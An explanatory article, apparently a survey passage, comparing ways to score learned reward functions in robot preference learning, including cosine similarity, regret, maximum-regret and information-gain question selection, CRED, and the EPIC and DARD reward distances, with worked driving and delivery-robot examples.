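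Standardising the features, as the APReL tutorial does, removes the cosine's dependence on units. Dividing each feature by its spread gives the same numbers whether the clearance was in millimetres or centimetres. (Standardising also subtracts a typical value from each feature, but this doesn't affect choices because it cancels in every feature difference.) The spread, however, depends on the set of trajectories used to calculate it. Speed varies more in a mix of city streets and motorways than on a motorway alone, so the standardised weight on speed differs between the two sets, and the cosine can differ too. The cosine therefore gives a single score for the whole task with standardised features only if the experimenter uses the same spreads throughout.

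### Features that rise and fall together

Standardising treats each feature separately, so it doesn't remove correlations between features. In ordinary cars, for instance, faster trips usually burn more fuel. When features are correlated like this, a learner can confuse their weights and still predict most choices. It can also get many choices wrong with weights that are nearly right.

The correlation between the true and estimated rewards takes this into account. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, which holds each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. Over the trajectories that Σ describes, the correlation of the two rewards is

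corr = w*ᵀΣŵ / √(w*ᵀΣw* · ŵᵀΣŵ)

The numerator is the covariance of the two rewards, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the cosine. Otherwise, the correlation and the cosine differ for some weights. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but their rewards are uncorrelated only if the two features are uncorrelated. The cosine of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is also 0, but their rewards are uncorrelated only if the features have the same variance.

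For a worked example, take speed and fuel use, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.9:

| True weights (speed, fuel) | Estimated weights | Cosine | Correlation of rewards | Wrong predictions by the angle formula | Wrong predictions with correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.90 | 50% | 14% |
| (1, −0.7) | (0.7, −1) | 0.94 | 0.26 | 11% | 42% |

The last column assumes that the features are normally distributed. The share of wrong predictions is then again an angle divided by 180 degrees, but the cosine of that angle is the correlation between the rewards.

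In the first row, the user likes speed and the learner believes that the user likes burning fuel. This belief is absurd, but it predicts 86 percent of choices correctly because the faster car usually burns more fuel. In the second row, the user likes speed a little more than they dislike fuel use, and the learner believes they dislike fuel use a little more than they like speed. In most pairs of trips, the main difference is that one is faster and uses more fuel. If a trip scores one unit higher on both features, its true reward rises by 0.3 and its estimated reward falls by 0.3. Both weight vectors give a high reward to trips that are fast and use little fuel, but such trips are rare.

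Correlation probably explains much of the gap that Aouad and colleagues found. If their feature differences followed a bell curve, disagreement on 13 percent of pairs would correspond to a correlation of about 0.92 between the rewards, even though the weights were 63 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.45. For their own method, the correlation would be 0.97, while the cosine is 0.75. On this reading, the chatbot answers differed mostly in directions where the estimated and true weights agreed, so errors in other directions widened the angle but changed few choices.

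An experimenter can make the cosine equal the correlation of the rewards by whitening the features, which means replacing them with uncorrelated combinations that have equal spread, and converting the weights to match. EPIC, a published distance between reward functions, also builds on a correlation between rewards. But a correlation holds only for the trajectories it was computed on. The learner that mistook a taste for speed for a taste for burning fuel does well until electric cars join the fleet. The low cosine between the original weights, which looked too harsh before, would have been a better warning of this failure than the high correlation.

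### One serious error among many correct weights

A cosine averages over features, so a learner with many features can get one of them badly wrong and still score well. With 20 equal weights, setting one to zero gives a cosine of √(19/20), or 0.975, and reversing its sign gives (19 − 1)/20, or 0.90. In general, if a feature accounts for a share s of the squared length of w*, dropping it gives √(1 − s) and reversing it gives 1 − 2s. With only four equal weights, the same two errors lower the cosine to 0.87 and 0.50.

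Cosine similarity doesn't account for how much a feature matters in rare situations. Suppose one of the 20 features is 1 if the car hits someone and 0 otherwise, and a collision happens in one trajectory out of 1,000. The feature's standard deviation is then about 0.032, so a collision raises the standardised feature by about 31.6. If all 20 standardised weights have size 1, a collision lowers the reward by about 31.6, while the other 19 features together, if uncorrelated, typically move it by about 4.4.

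A learner that reverses the sign of the collision weight gives a collision a reward of 31.6. Its cosine is 0.90, but its planner will steer towards a collision whenever it can. A learner that drops the weight has a cosine of 0.975 and will accept a collision for the slightest gain in comfort. Neither error would show up clearly in a test on random pairs, because the true and estimated rewards can disagree only on pairs in which exactly one trajectory has a collision, and these make up 0.2 percent of the total.

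Standardising makes this case worse. If the other 19 features have a spread of 1 and the collision feature is left unscaled, its true weight is −31.6 and the others have weights of size 1. Dropping it would then give a cosine of 0.14, and reversing it would give −0.96. These low scores are partly luck, because another choice of units would hide the error again. But dividing by the spread systematically gives features that vary often more influence on the cosine than rare disasters, which hardly vary.

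The limit on regret reflects the danger if D includes trajectories with collisions. For the dropped weight, |w*| sin θ is exactly 1, so the limit equals D, which is at least 31.6. An experimenter who measured D only on ordinary driving would miss the danger. Karwowski and colleagues cite a more general result from 2020, in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that leaves out some of the features a person cares about can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes.

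### What a learner scores by chance

Whether a cosine of 0.8 is good depends on what a random guess would score. If ŵ points in a random direction, its cosine with w* averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d for d features. This is because the squared components of a unit vector sum to 1, so the component along any given direction has an average square of 1/d. With four features, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a lucky guess can easily be mistaken for learning. With many features, random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Karwowski and colleagues rely on this in their experiments when they blend one random reward into another to get estimates at a range of distances from the true reward.

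By this standard, the 63-degree angle that Aouad and colleagues report for the usual method is better than it looks. Its cosine of 0.45 is about 24 standard deviations above chance with 2,880 features, but would be less than one standard deviation above chance with three.

The baseline cosine is much higher if all the weights are positive. Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew both the true weights and the estimates uniformly between 0 and 1, assuming positive weights without loss of generality. An experimenter can flip the sign of a feature that everyone dislikes, but the learner is then given in advance whether each feature counts for or against an option. Two vectors drawn this way tend to have a high cosine even if they are independent. The product of two independent weights averages 1/4 and the square of one weight averages 1/3, so with many features the cosine approaches (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75.

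| Number of features | Random directions: standard deviation around 0 | Independent weights from 0 to 1: average cosine | Equal weights as a fixed guess: average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Very many | near 0 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Wilde and Alonso-Mora's tasks have three, four and eight features, so a cosine near 0.8 is about what chance produces in their data. The last column gives a stricter comparison, a learner that ignores every answer and always reports equal weights. With four features, it scores 0.88 on average. A Bayesian learner that knows the weights lie between 0 and 1 starts from this same estimate, because it is the mean of the initial belief. If its curve ends at 0.95, the answers have raised the cosine by only 0.07. A learner that also had to find the signs could start near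 0 and reach the same 0.95. Standardising the features doesn't remove this advantage, because dividing a feature by its spread never changes the sign of its weight.

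## Numerical comparisons of the cosine with the behaviour it leads to

Geometrically, a wide range of regret is possible at any given cosine. Several groups have computed both the cosine and the quality of the resulting behaviour for the same estimated weights, to see where actual robot tasks fall in that range.

### Two ways to score a trajectory

To measure regret, an experimenter fixes one task, such as a road with another car at a given starting point, and runs the planner twice, once with the true weights and once with the estimated ones. The experimenter then scores both trajectories with the true weights. Regret is the difference between the two scores, and relative reward is their ratio:

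relative reward = w*·φ(ξ̂) / w*·φ(ξ*)

A robot that behaves as well as possible has a regret of 0 and a relative reward of 1. If all the rewards are negative, as costs are, experimenters invert the fraction so that 1 is still the best score.

Suppose the driving example has only two possible trajectories. The fast one stays close to the other car and has features (4, 0), and the slow one keeps its distance and has features (0, 4). For a user with weights (0.6, 0.8), the slow trajectory has a reward of 3.2 and the fast one 2.4.

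| Estimated weights | Cosine | Trajectory chosen | Regret | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.80 | slow | 0 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | fast | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The estimate with the higher cosine produces the worse drive.

Both behavioural scores can change even when the robot's choices stay the same. If the experimenter measures speed from a baseline that adds 10 to both speeds, every true reward rises by 6. The relative reward of the fast trajectory then rises from 0.75 to 0.91, while the regret stays the same. Regret, however, doubles if the true weights double. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) divides the average regret by the average range of the true utility because some settings offer only low-stakes choices, and this also removes the effect of scale. On the two-trajectory road, the range and the regret are both 0.8, so the normalised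 regret is 1, which means the robot took the worse trajectory.

### Two estimates, two goals

Wilde and Alonso-Mora give numbers for their navigation example, in which the estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) have the same cosine but suit different goals. The robot drives at constant speed and can choose its turning radius within limits. The two features are the negated length and jerkiness of the path. In the table, A is the first estimate and B the second.

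| | Cosine | Goal 1: true reward | Relative reward | Regret | Goal 2: true reward | Relative reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1 | −5.84 | 1 | 0 | −3.39 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimate A | 0.98 | −5.92 | 0.98 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B | 0.98 | −6.36 | 0.92 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 1 | 0 |

(The published table has .1 for estimate B's relative reward at the second goal. The regret of 0 in the same row implies that it should be 1.)

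Averaged over both goals, the relative rewards of A and B are almost equal, at about 0.97 and 0.96. The equal cosines therefore match the average result across the two tasks fairly well, but not the result on either task alone. Average regret is still lower for A (0.13) than for B (0.26), because B's one mistake comes on the longer route.

### Random estimates on three robot tasks

Wilde and Alonso-Mora then tested whether such cases are common. They used three tasks:

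- a navigation task like the one above, with closeness to people as a third feature
- the driving simulator from the earlier studies, with four features
- a robot arm that serves drinks, with eight features for the choice of drink and the way the arm moves over a plate and a stove

For each task, they drew 100 weight vectors with every weight between 0 and 1. They picked users from this set at random and treated all 100 vectors as possible estimates of each user's weights. They computed the cosine and the relative reward for each estimate and correlated the two. They repeated this 40 times with new weight vectors, which gave 1,000 pairs of a user and a task instance, such as a particular start and goal.

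The Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how well one ranking matches another. Both are 1 for a perfect match.

| Cosine against relative reward | Navigation | Driving | Serving drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Pearson correlation | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Lowest and highest | −0.30, 0.96 | −0.39, 0.96 | −0.06, 0.87 |
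| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

These means and standard deviations imply that a straight line fitted to the cosines would explain, on average, between 23 and 30 percent of the variance in relative reward. But the cosine predicts the reward almost perfectly for some users and instances, while for others a higher cosine tends to go with slightly worse behaviour.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora sort their plots into four patterns. In some plots, relative reward rises roughly in a straight line with the cosine. In others, the task is so easy that most estimates with a cosine above 0.5 produce nearly optimal behaviour, so the cosine makes the learner look much worse than it is. In a third group, relative reward stays low over most of the range and rises steeply only near a cosine of 1, so a fairly high cosine can accompany poor behaviour. The remaining plots show little or no structure.

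In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's most striking example, which belongs to the steep group, estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 had a relative reward below 0.25 for one user in the navigation task. They normalised the relative rewards in each plot, so a value below 0.25 probably means that the path was close to the worst that any of the sampled estimates produced, not that the robot earned less than a quarter of the attainable reward.

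These correlations describe random errors, since Wilde and Alonso-Mora did no learning in the experiment. A learner's errors aren't random, because it learns from comparisons of particular trajectories. Those comparisons correct the weights in the directions in which the trajectories differ, so the remaining errors lie mostly in other directions. If the robot later chooses among trajectories similar to the ones compared, these errors may have little effect on its choice.

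The slider study by Wilde and colleagues fits this explanation. They drew 71 sets of true weights for a driving task with ten features and simulated each with four settings for how readily the user moves the slider to its end, which made 284 runs per method. After 20 slider answers, the scores were:

| Rule for choosing questions | Cosine | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.86 | 1.00 |
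| Maximum regret | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The first two rules led to optimal driving even though their cosines differed by 0.10. The random and maximum-regret rules had almost the same cosine, but only the maximum-regret rule led to optimal driving. The differences in reward are small, partly because the driving was already close to optimal under every rule. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) reports regret as well as the cosine because estimates with a low cosine can still lead to behaviour close to what the person demonstrated.

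Wilde and Alonso-Mora also acknowledge that their planning problems were relatively simple, so it is unclear how severe the mismatch is in realistic settings. They also did not examine how often the mismatch had misled published comparisons.

### Good behaviour on one task, poor behaviour on the next

If the cosine predicts behaviour poorly, one can measure the behaviour directly, but the measurement covers only the tested task. In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's example, a robot that carries dishes well in one kitchen may still do badly in another.

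To test how well the score carries over to other instances of the same task, they trained on one instance of each task, tested on others, and correlated the relative reward of the same estimates across instances. The table compares these correlations with those for the cosine.

| Mean correlation | Navigation | Driving | Serving drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with relative reward (Pearson) | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
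| Training with test relative reward (Pearson) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Cosine with relative reward (Spearman) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Training with test relative reward (Spearman) | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

On the navigation task, good behaviour in training predicted good behaviour elsewhere no better than the cosine did. In the driving simulator, it ranked the estimates better than the cosine did, but was about as weak a linear predictor. Only the drink-serving task showed a strong link by both measures, and even there the correlation was negative for some users and instances.

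Some of the weakness may come from instances that are too easy. In two of the driving instances, almost every estimate was close to optimal for four of the five users in the plots. Since the estimates hardly differed there, no training score could have predicted their order. But Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that however close to 1 the relative reward is in training, it can be arbitrarily close to 0 in some test instances. In a test task, the robot may have to choose between two trajectories that slightly wrong weights rank in the wrong order.

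An earlier experiment gave a much more favourable result for behavioural scores. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) generated 40 simulated users of the driving simulator and 200 estimates for each. They created five test cases by moving the other car's starting position. Their path error, a form of regret relative to the best attainable cost, had a correlation of 0.92 between its training and test values. The cosine, which they converted into an error between 0 and 1, had a correlation of only 0.28 with the test error. With additional driving features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

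The same simulator thus gave a correlation of 0.92 in one study and 0.48 in the other. One likely reason is that the studies used different users. In the 2020 study, the true weights could be negative, and some users wanted the car not to follow the road. A learner that gets such a sign wrong drives badly wherever the other car starts. In the later study, all weights were positive, and estimates differed only in how they balanced the features. The 2020 correlation also appears to have been computed over all the users together, whereas the later one is an average of separate correlations.

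The 2020 data also show that, in this simulator, a sufficiently high cosine went with optimal driving on new tasks. When the weight error was between 0 and 0.01, which corresponds to a cosine of at least 0.98, the test error was 0 in every scenario. At lower cosines, the test error varied widely.

### Choosing questions by their regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith also used regret to choose the questions. In a test with 3,000 random weight vectors on the driving task, they found that the weight errors were spread evenly, while the path errors fell into a few clusters. Many different weights led to almost the same path. A learner that tries to estimate the weights precisely may therefore ask about differences that never affect the robot's behaviour.

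Their rule looks for the most costly mistake that the robot could still make:

1. Draw a set of weight vectors (200 in the driving simulator) and compute the best path for each.
2. For each pair of vectors, work out how much worse each one's best path is than the other's when judged by the other's weights, and add the two regrets.
3. Multiply the sum by the probability of each of the two vectors under the current belief.
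4. Show the user the two paths from the highest-scoring pair.

On the road with two trajectories, the weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) both lead to the slow trajectory, so the rule gives this pair a score of zero and the user is never asked to decide between them.

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with Bıyık and colleagues' information gain rule over ten questions and 200 repetitions. In the four-feature driving simulator, information gain achieved a higher cosine similarity to the true weights, but the two rules led to equally good driving overall. Maximum regret had lower path error between the second and eighth questions, and information gain had slightly lower path error in the last two.

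Neither rule recovered the weights well with additional driving features, but maximum regret brought the mean and median path error close to 0 by the eighth question. Information gain improved little after the sixth question, and its median error was still about 0.05 after the tenth.

In a third task, a mobile robot crossed a building in which the user had marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable. Each area had its own weight, and travel time was the nineteenth feature. The two rules produced equally poor and erratic cosines. But the paths learned with maximum regret had converged in nearly all runs after five questions, while those learned with information gain still had a mean error of about 0.15 after eight.

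Maximum regret also produced easier questions, because the paths it compares differ greatly in cost. In the four-feature simulator, the simulated user picked the better path with an average probability of 0.94 under maximum regret and 0.84 under information gain. With more driving features, the probabilities were 0.96 and 0.92, and in the building both were 0.99.

The comparison favours maximum regret, since the rule selects questions by nearly the same quantity that the path error measures. The building task also shows a drawback of learning only what the current task requires. When Wilde and colleagues gave the robot new starting points and goals there, they found no correlation between its path errors in training and testing. The robot had learned about the areas near its route and little about the rest. Its poor cosine reflected this gap in its knowledge, but didn't predict the size of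 the test errors either.

### Choosing questions for another domain

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, share the criticism of information gain but see a practical problem with maximum regret, which needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any candidate weights. In their framework, the experimenter instead supplies a measure of how well two reward functions agree. The true reward is unknown during learning, so the learner can't compare its estimate with it. For each possible question, it instead takes the belief that would follow each answer and compares pairs of weight vectors drawn from that belief. It selects the question expected to produce the most agreement between pairs.

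If two weight vectors agree perfectly by the chosen measure, the learner does not need to tell them apart. One measure is the probability each reward function assigns to the choices the other would make. Another, the ρ-projection, converts each function's rewards for a fixed list of trajectories into softmax probabilities and takes the distance between the two resulting lists. Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the same framework.

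Ellis and colleagues first ran an experiment on synthetic trajectories with 15 features and 50 sets of true weights. In the source domain, where the learner asked its questions, all the features followed a standard normal distribution. In the target domain, where the learned reward had to work, ten of them took values very close to −1 or 1. Both new rules clearly beat information gain in the target domain, whether the rewards were scored by predicted choices or by the ρ-projection. Each rule also did best on the measure it was built to optimise.

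They found the same advantage over information gain in a simulation of a robot that feeds a patient, where the learner asked about one model of robot arm and the experimenters tested the reward on another. The advantage also held for Reddit comments, with a forum on veterinary questions as the source and one on philosophy as the target. On the Reddit data, however, the rule based on predicted choices outperformed the ρ-projection rule even when scored by ρ-projection, so matching the rule to the measure doesn't always give the best score.

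Ellis and colleagues motivate their approach by the behaviour that a reward induces, but their scores compare predictions, rankings and reward-function distances on existing trajectories. None involves running a planner and measuring regret. The paper also doesn't report the cosine, which in the synthetic task would have helped to separate a better sense of which features matter from a better estimate of how decisively the user chooses. A feature that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal one, so if the features are independent, the cosine in that task equals the correlation between the true and estimated rewards in both domains.

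### CRED and its changing measures

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) still select questions by information gain, but from a wider range. Their method, CRED, draws weight vectors from the belief, keeps a varied subset with low cosines between them, computes the best trajectory for each, and picks the most informative pair of trajectories. An outer search also alters the environment, for example by turning grass into gravel, to find settings in which the candidate weights lead to visibly different routes.

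Tung and colleagues trained the method on one environment with ten simulated users and tested the learned rewards in other environments. They used three scores instead of the cosine: the percentage of true reward lost, the share of states in which the learned policy takes the same action as the best one, and the overlap between the places the two policies visit. All three are averages over the belief, so they also penalise remaining uncertainty.

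| Final results in the test environments | Reward difference | Same action | Overlap of visited places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: CRED | −0.70% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid world: random trajectories | −4.43% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Grid world: policy from the mean belief | −6.32% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Street map: CRED | −0.01% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Street map: random trajectories | −0.33% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Street map: policy from the mean belief | −0.62% | 0.99 | 0.97 |

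CRED leads on every measure, with statistically significant advantages in the grid world. The behavioural measures rank the baselines differently, though. In the grid world, the policy from the mean belief matches the best policy's actions slightly more often than the random-trajectory method does, but loses more reward. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they illustrate that matching more actions doesn't always earn more reward, because the reward lost by a wrong turn depends on where it happens. On the street map, agreement was about 90 percent before the first question, since any policy that heads for the goal gets most actions right.

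A year later, *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an extended version on a lunar lander, a robot arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and street navigation. It scored the learned rewards by their correlation with the true ones over a grid of feature vectors, and reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 on the three tasks. The paper calls this measure accuracy, but it is closer to the cosine than to the behavioural scores of 2025. On a full grid, the features are uncorrelated by construction, so the correlation equals the cosine after each weight is multiplied by the spread of its feature. Unlike the plain cosine, the score therefore doesn't depend on the features' units, but it may include combinations of features that no trajectory has, and it doesn't involve a planner.

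Tung and colleagues also applied the measure to 25 people, whom they told to prefer keeping the arm away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt roads. After six questions per task, the median correlation with the intended reward was 0.97 for the arm and 0.78 for the delivery robot, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for the stronger baseline. The experimenters set the true weights by translating the instructions into numbers (for instance, −2 for electronics and −1 for path length, before scaling), so part of any mismatch could come from that translation rather than from the learner.

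### Should weights or behaviour count?

Roboticists disagree about which score matters more. Wilde, Kulić and Smith argue that people don't care which weights a planner uses and judge a robot by what it does. Ellis and colleagues likewise hold that the exact weights matter only through their effect on the task the robot will face. On this view, a learner that has a cosine of 0.76 but drives optimally has succeeded, and asking the user more questions would waste their time.

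*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) acknowledges the published criticism of the cosine but rejects regret as unsuitable because it studies learning a reward, not optimising one. It keeps the cosine for simulated users and adds a score for predicting held-out choices. The newer *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) also uses the cosine, averaging it over the whole belief so that an uncertain learner can't get a perfect score.

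One substantial argument for this position is that correct weights work in any task with the same features, whereas a trajectory may be good only where the robot learned it. For example, the mobile robot mastered only one route through the building. But the argument applies fully only to a cosine of 1. At 0.98, the navigation robot lost 8 percent on one goal and nothing on the other.

The other argument is that regret mixes faults in the learned reward with faults in the planner. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, argue that when a policy trained by reinforcement learning behaves badly, the reward may be wrong, or the training may have failed to optimise a correct reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the result can depend on the algorithm, the network architecture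 and the amount of compute. Testing a policy can also miss faults in the reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found learned rewards that couldn't train a new policy from scratch, a failure that a test of the policy trained alongside the reward may not detect.

This objection is weaker for a small robot task with a reliable planner. In the building, Wilde, Kulić and Smith could always compute the best path. In the driving simulator, their optimiser sometimes returned a poor path, so they compared it with a stored set and used a stored path whenever one was better. An experimenter can also check the planner by running it on the true weights. If a trajectory planned with the estimate scores higher than the one planned with the true weights, the relative reward exceeds 1, and the planner must have failed to find the best trajectory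 for the true weights.

The dependence on the chosen task is harder to remove. Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend testing on several instances and suggest searching for those on which the learned weights do worst. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* similarly uses linear programming to compute the exact worst-case regret over all inputs for its own decision problems. It also reports the average regret and, separately, the error in the weights. It proves that if the absolute errors in the weights add up to at most ε, the regret is at most 2ε. The worst-case figure doesn't depend on which test tasks an experimenter picks, but it does require a description of every situation in which the learned weights might be used to make a decision.

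## Distances between reward functions instead of weights

Regret depends on the test task, and cosine similarity depends on how the experimenter parameterizes the reward. Several groups have therefore looked for a distance that compares the rewards themselves, needs no planner, and is zero when two reward functions favour the same behaviour. Such a distance also works for neural network rewards, which have no short list of weights to compare.

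### When different rewards order all policies alike

So far, a reward has been a score for a whole trajectory. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the agent usually receives a reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′. It tries to maximise the discounted total, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

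Suppose a delivery robot can be at a shelf, in a corridor or at a table, and γ is 0.5. The original reward pays 1 for every step that ends at the table and 0 for any other step. Like multiplying every reward by a positive number, potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, though less obviously. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for each move:

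γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With potentials of 0 for the shelf, 2 for the corridor and 4 for the table, the two rewards are:

| Move from | Original: to shelf | to corridor | to table | Shaped: to shelf | to corridor | to table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

A robot that goes straight from the shelf to the table and stays there earns the same total under both rewards, although the two reward tables look very different. It earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 under the original reward and 3 − 1/2 − 1/4 − … = 2 under the shaped one. If it stops in the corridor for good, it earns 0 under both. The robot gains a state's potential on arriving and gives it back on leaving, so the two totals differ only by the potential of the starting state. A robot that starts in the corridor earns 2 less under the shaped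 reward whatever it does, so the ranking of its policies stays the same.

Comparing weights can make a shaping term look like an error even though it doesn't change behaviour. Suppose one feature is arrival at the table and the other is the shaping term, which a designer might call "progress". The original weights are (1, 0) and the shaped weights are (1, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.71. Weights of (1, 10) would have a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the original and still produce the same behaviour. If trajectories start in the same state, end in the same state and take the same number of steps, their total progress is equal, so a learner could not find the weight on progress by comparing them.

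Subtracting one table of rewards from the other is a poor way to measure how differently they order policies. Skalse (2025) points out in *STARC*, a blog post about the distance of that name, that a reward is far from a large multiple of itself even though both order policies the same way, and that a tiny reward is close to its negative, which reverses the order.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the post, lists every harmless change to a reward function for a known environment. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. S′-redistribution shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to the left or right room with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each room has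 the same average as 2 for the left and 0 for the right. Rewards for impossible moves can also take any value, since those moves have zero probability.

### How EPIC removes the shaping

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first widely used distance of this kind, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It has four steps:

1. For each state, compute m(s), the average reward for leaving it when the next state is drawn at random from all states. Compute the average of these averages, M.
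2. Replace every reward by its canonical form: C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.
3. Do the same for the second reward function, and compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a set of moves. The experimenter chooses how often each move occurs in this set, the coverage distribution.
4. Convert the correlation into the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

(The full version also averages over actions.) For the shaped reward in the example, the averages m are 4/3 for the shelf, −2/3 for the corridor and −8/3 for the table, and M is −2/3. The move from shelf to table has the canonical reward 3 − 4/3 − 4/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. For the original reward, m is 1/3 in every state, and the same move has the canonical reward 1 + 1/6 − 1/3 − 1/6 = 2/3. Across all nine moves, both canonical rewards are 2/3 for moves that end at the table and −1/3 for the rest, so the correlation is 1 and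 the distance is 0.

The "corridor reward" really is wrong. It gives 1 for arriving at either the table or the corridor, so a robot that optimises it may stay in the corridor for ever and get nothing under the original reward. Over the nine moves, its correlation with the original is 0.5, and the distance is √(0.5/2) = 0.5.

| Compared with the original reward | Same order of policies? | Cosine of the nine rewards | EPIC distance |
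|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | yes | 0.27 | 0 |
| Corridor reward | no | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The cosine prefers the corridor reward, and EPIC prefers the harmless one.

EPIC is still closely related to the cosine. A Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists after subtracting each list's mean, and the Pearson distance that EPIC uses is the sine of half that angle. The distance is 0 for rewards that agree, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. A correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07. Because EPIC compares rewards instead of weights, the units of the features don't matter and the distance accounts for correlations between features, as the covariance-weighted correlation does for whole trajectories.

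### What a small distance guarantees

EPIC can also detect differences that a test of behaviour misses. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a three-by-three grid with a cliff. When every step succeeds, the same policy is best for both rewards, so a test of behaviour in that environment would not distinguish them. When the agent can slip, one of the rewards favours walking along the far edge to avoid a fall. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

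They then tested learned rewards in a simulated maze. They gave the learners synthetic data generated from a known true reward, then trained new policies on each learned reward, once in the same maze and once in a maze with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, changed maze |
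|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (better of two) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the learned rewards, a small distance was associated with good driving around both walls. Gleave and colleagues also hand-designed a misleading reward, Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal. An agent that optimises Mirage goes to that spot. Random moves rarely reach it and expert moves never do, so with either as the coverage distribution, Mirage measures as closer to the true reward than any learned reward. Only a mixture of random and expert moves revealed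 the problem. Rare collisions are missed in the same way, because they barely affect a correlation over ordinary trajectories.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret:

regret ≤ 16K · |R| · EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

|R| is the size of the true reward. K says how many times more often an optimal policy may make some move than the coverage distribution includes it. The limit holds even in environments that nobody tested, as long as the coverage distribution includes the moves that matter there. But it is very loose. For the corridor reward, K is 9 and the limit comes to more than 80, although no policy in the example can earn more than 2. It shows that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, and says little about a distance of 0.1.

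### Moves that cannot happen

Step 1 of EPIC pairs every state with every other state, even when the agent cannot move from one to the other. This is harmless for a hand-written reward, or even useful, because a later environment might allow the move. But a learned reward's values for impossible moves are arbitrary, because those moves never occur in the training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

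In the delivery robot example, suppose a wall separates the shelf from the table, so the robot has to use the corridor in both directions. A learner recovers the original reward, except that it gives −5 to the impossible jump from shelf to table. This "glitch reward" produces the same behaviour as the original.

Wulfe and colleagues' distance, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws the next states from a model of the environment instead of from all states. Its canonical form is

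C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + E[γR(s′, S″) − R(s, S′) − γR(S′, S″)]

where S′ is a state the agent can reach from s, and S″ is one it can reach from s′. Here are both distances from the original reward, with correlations taken over the seven possible moves:

| | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward (harmless) | 0 | 0 |
| Glitch reward (harmless) | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Corridor reward (harmful) | 0.55 | 0.60 |

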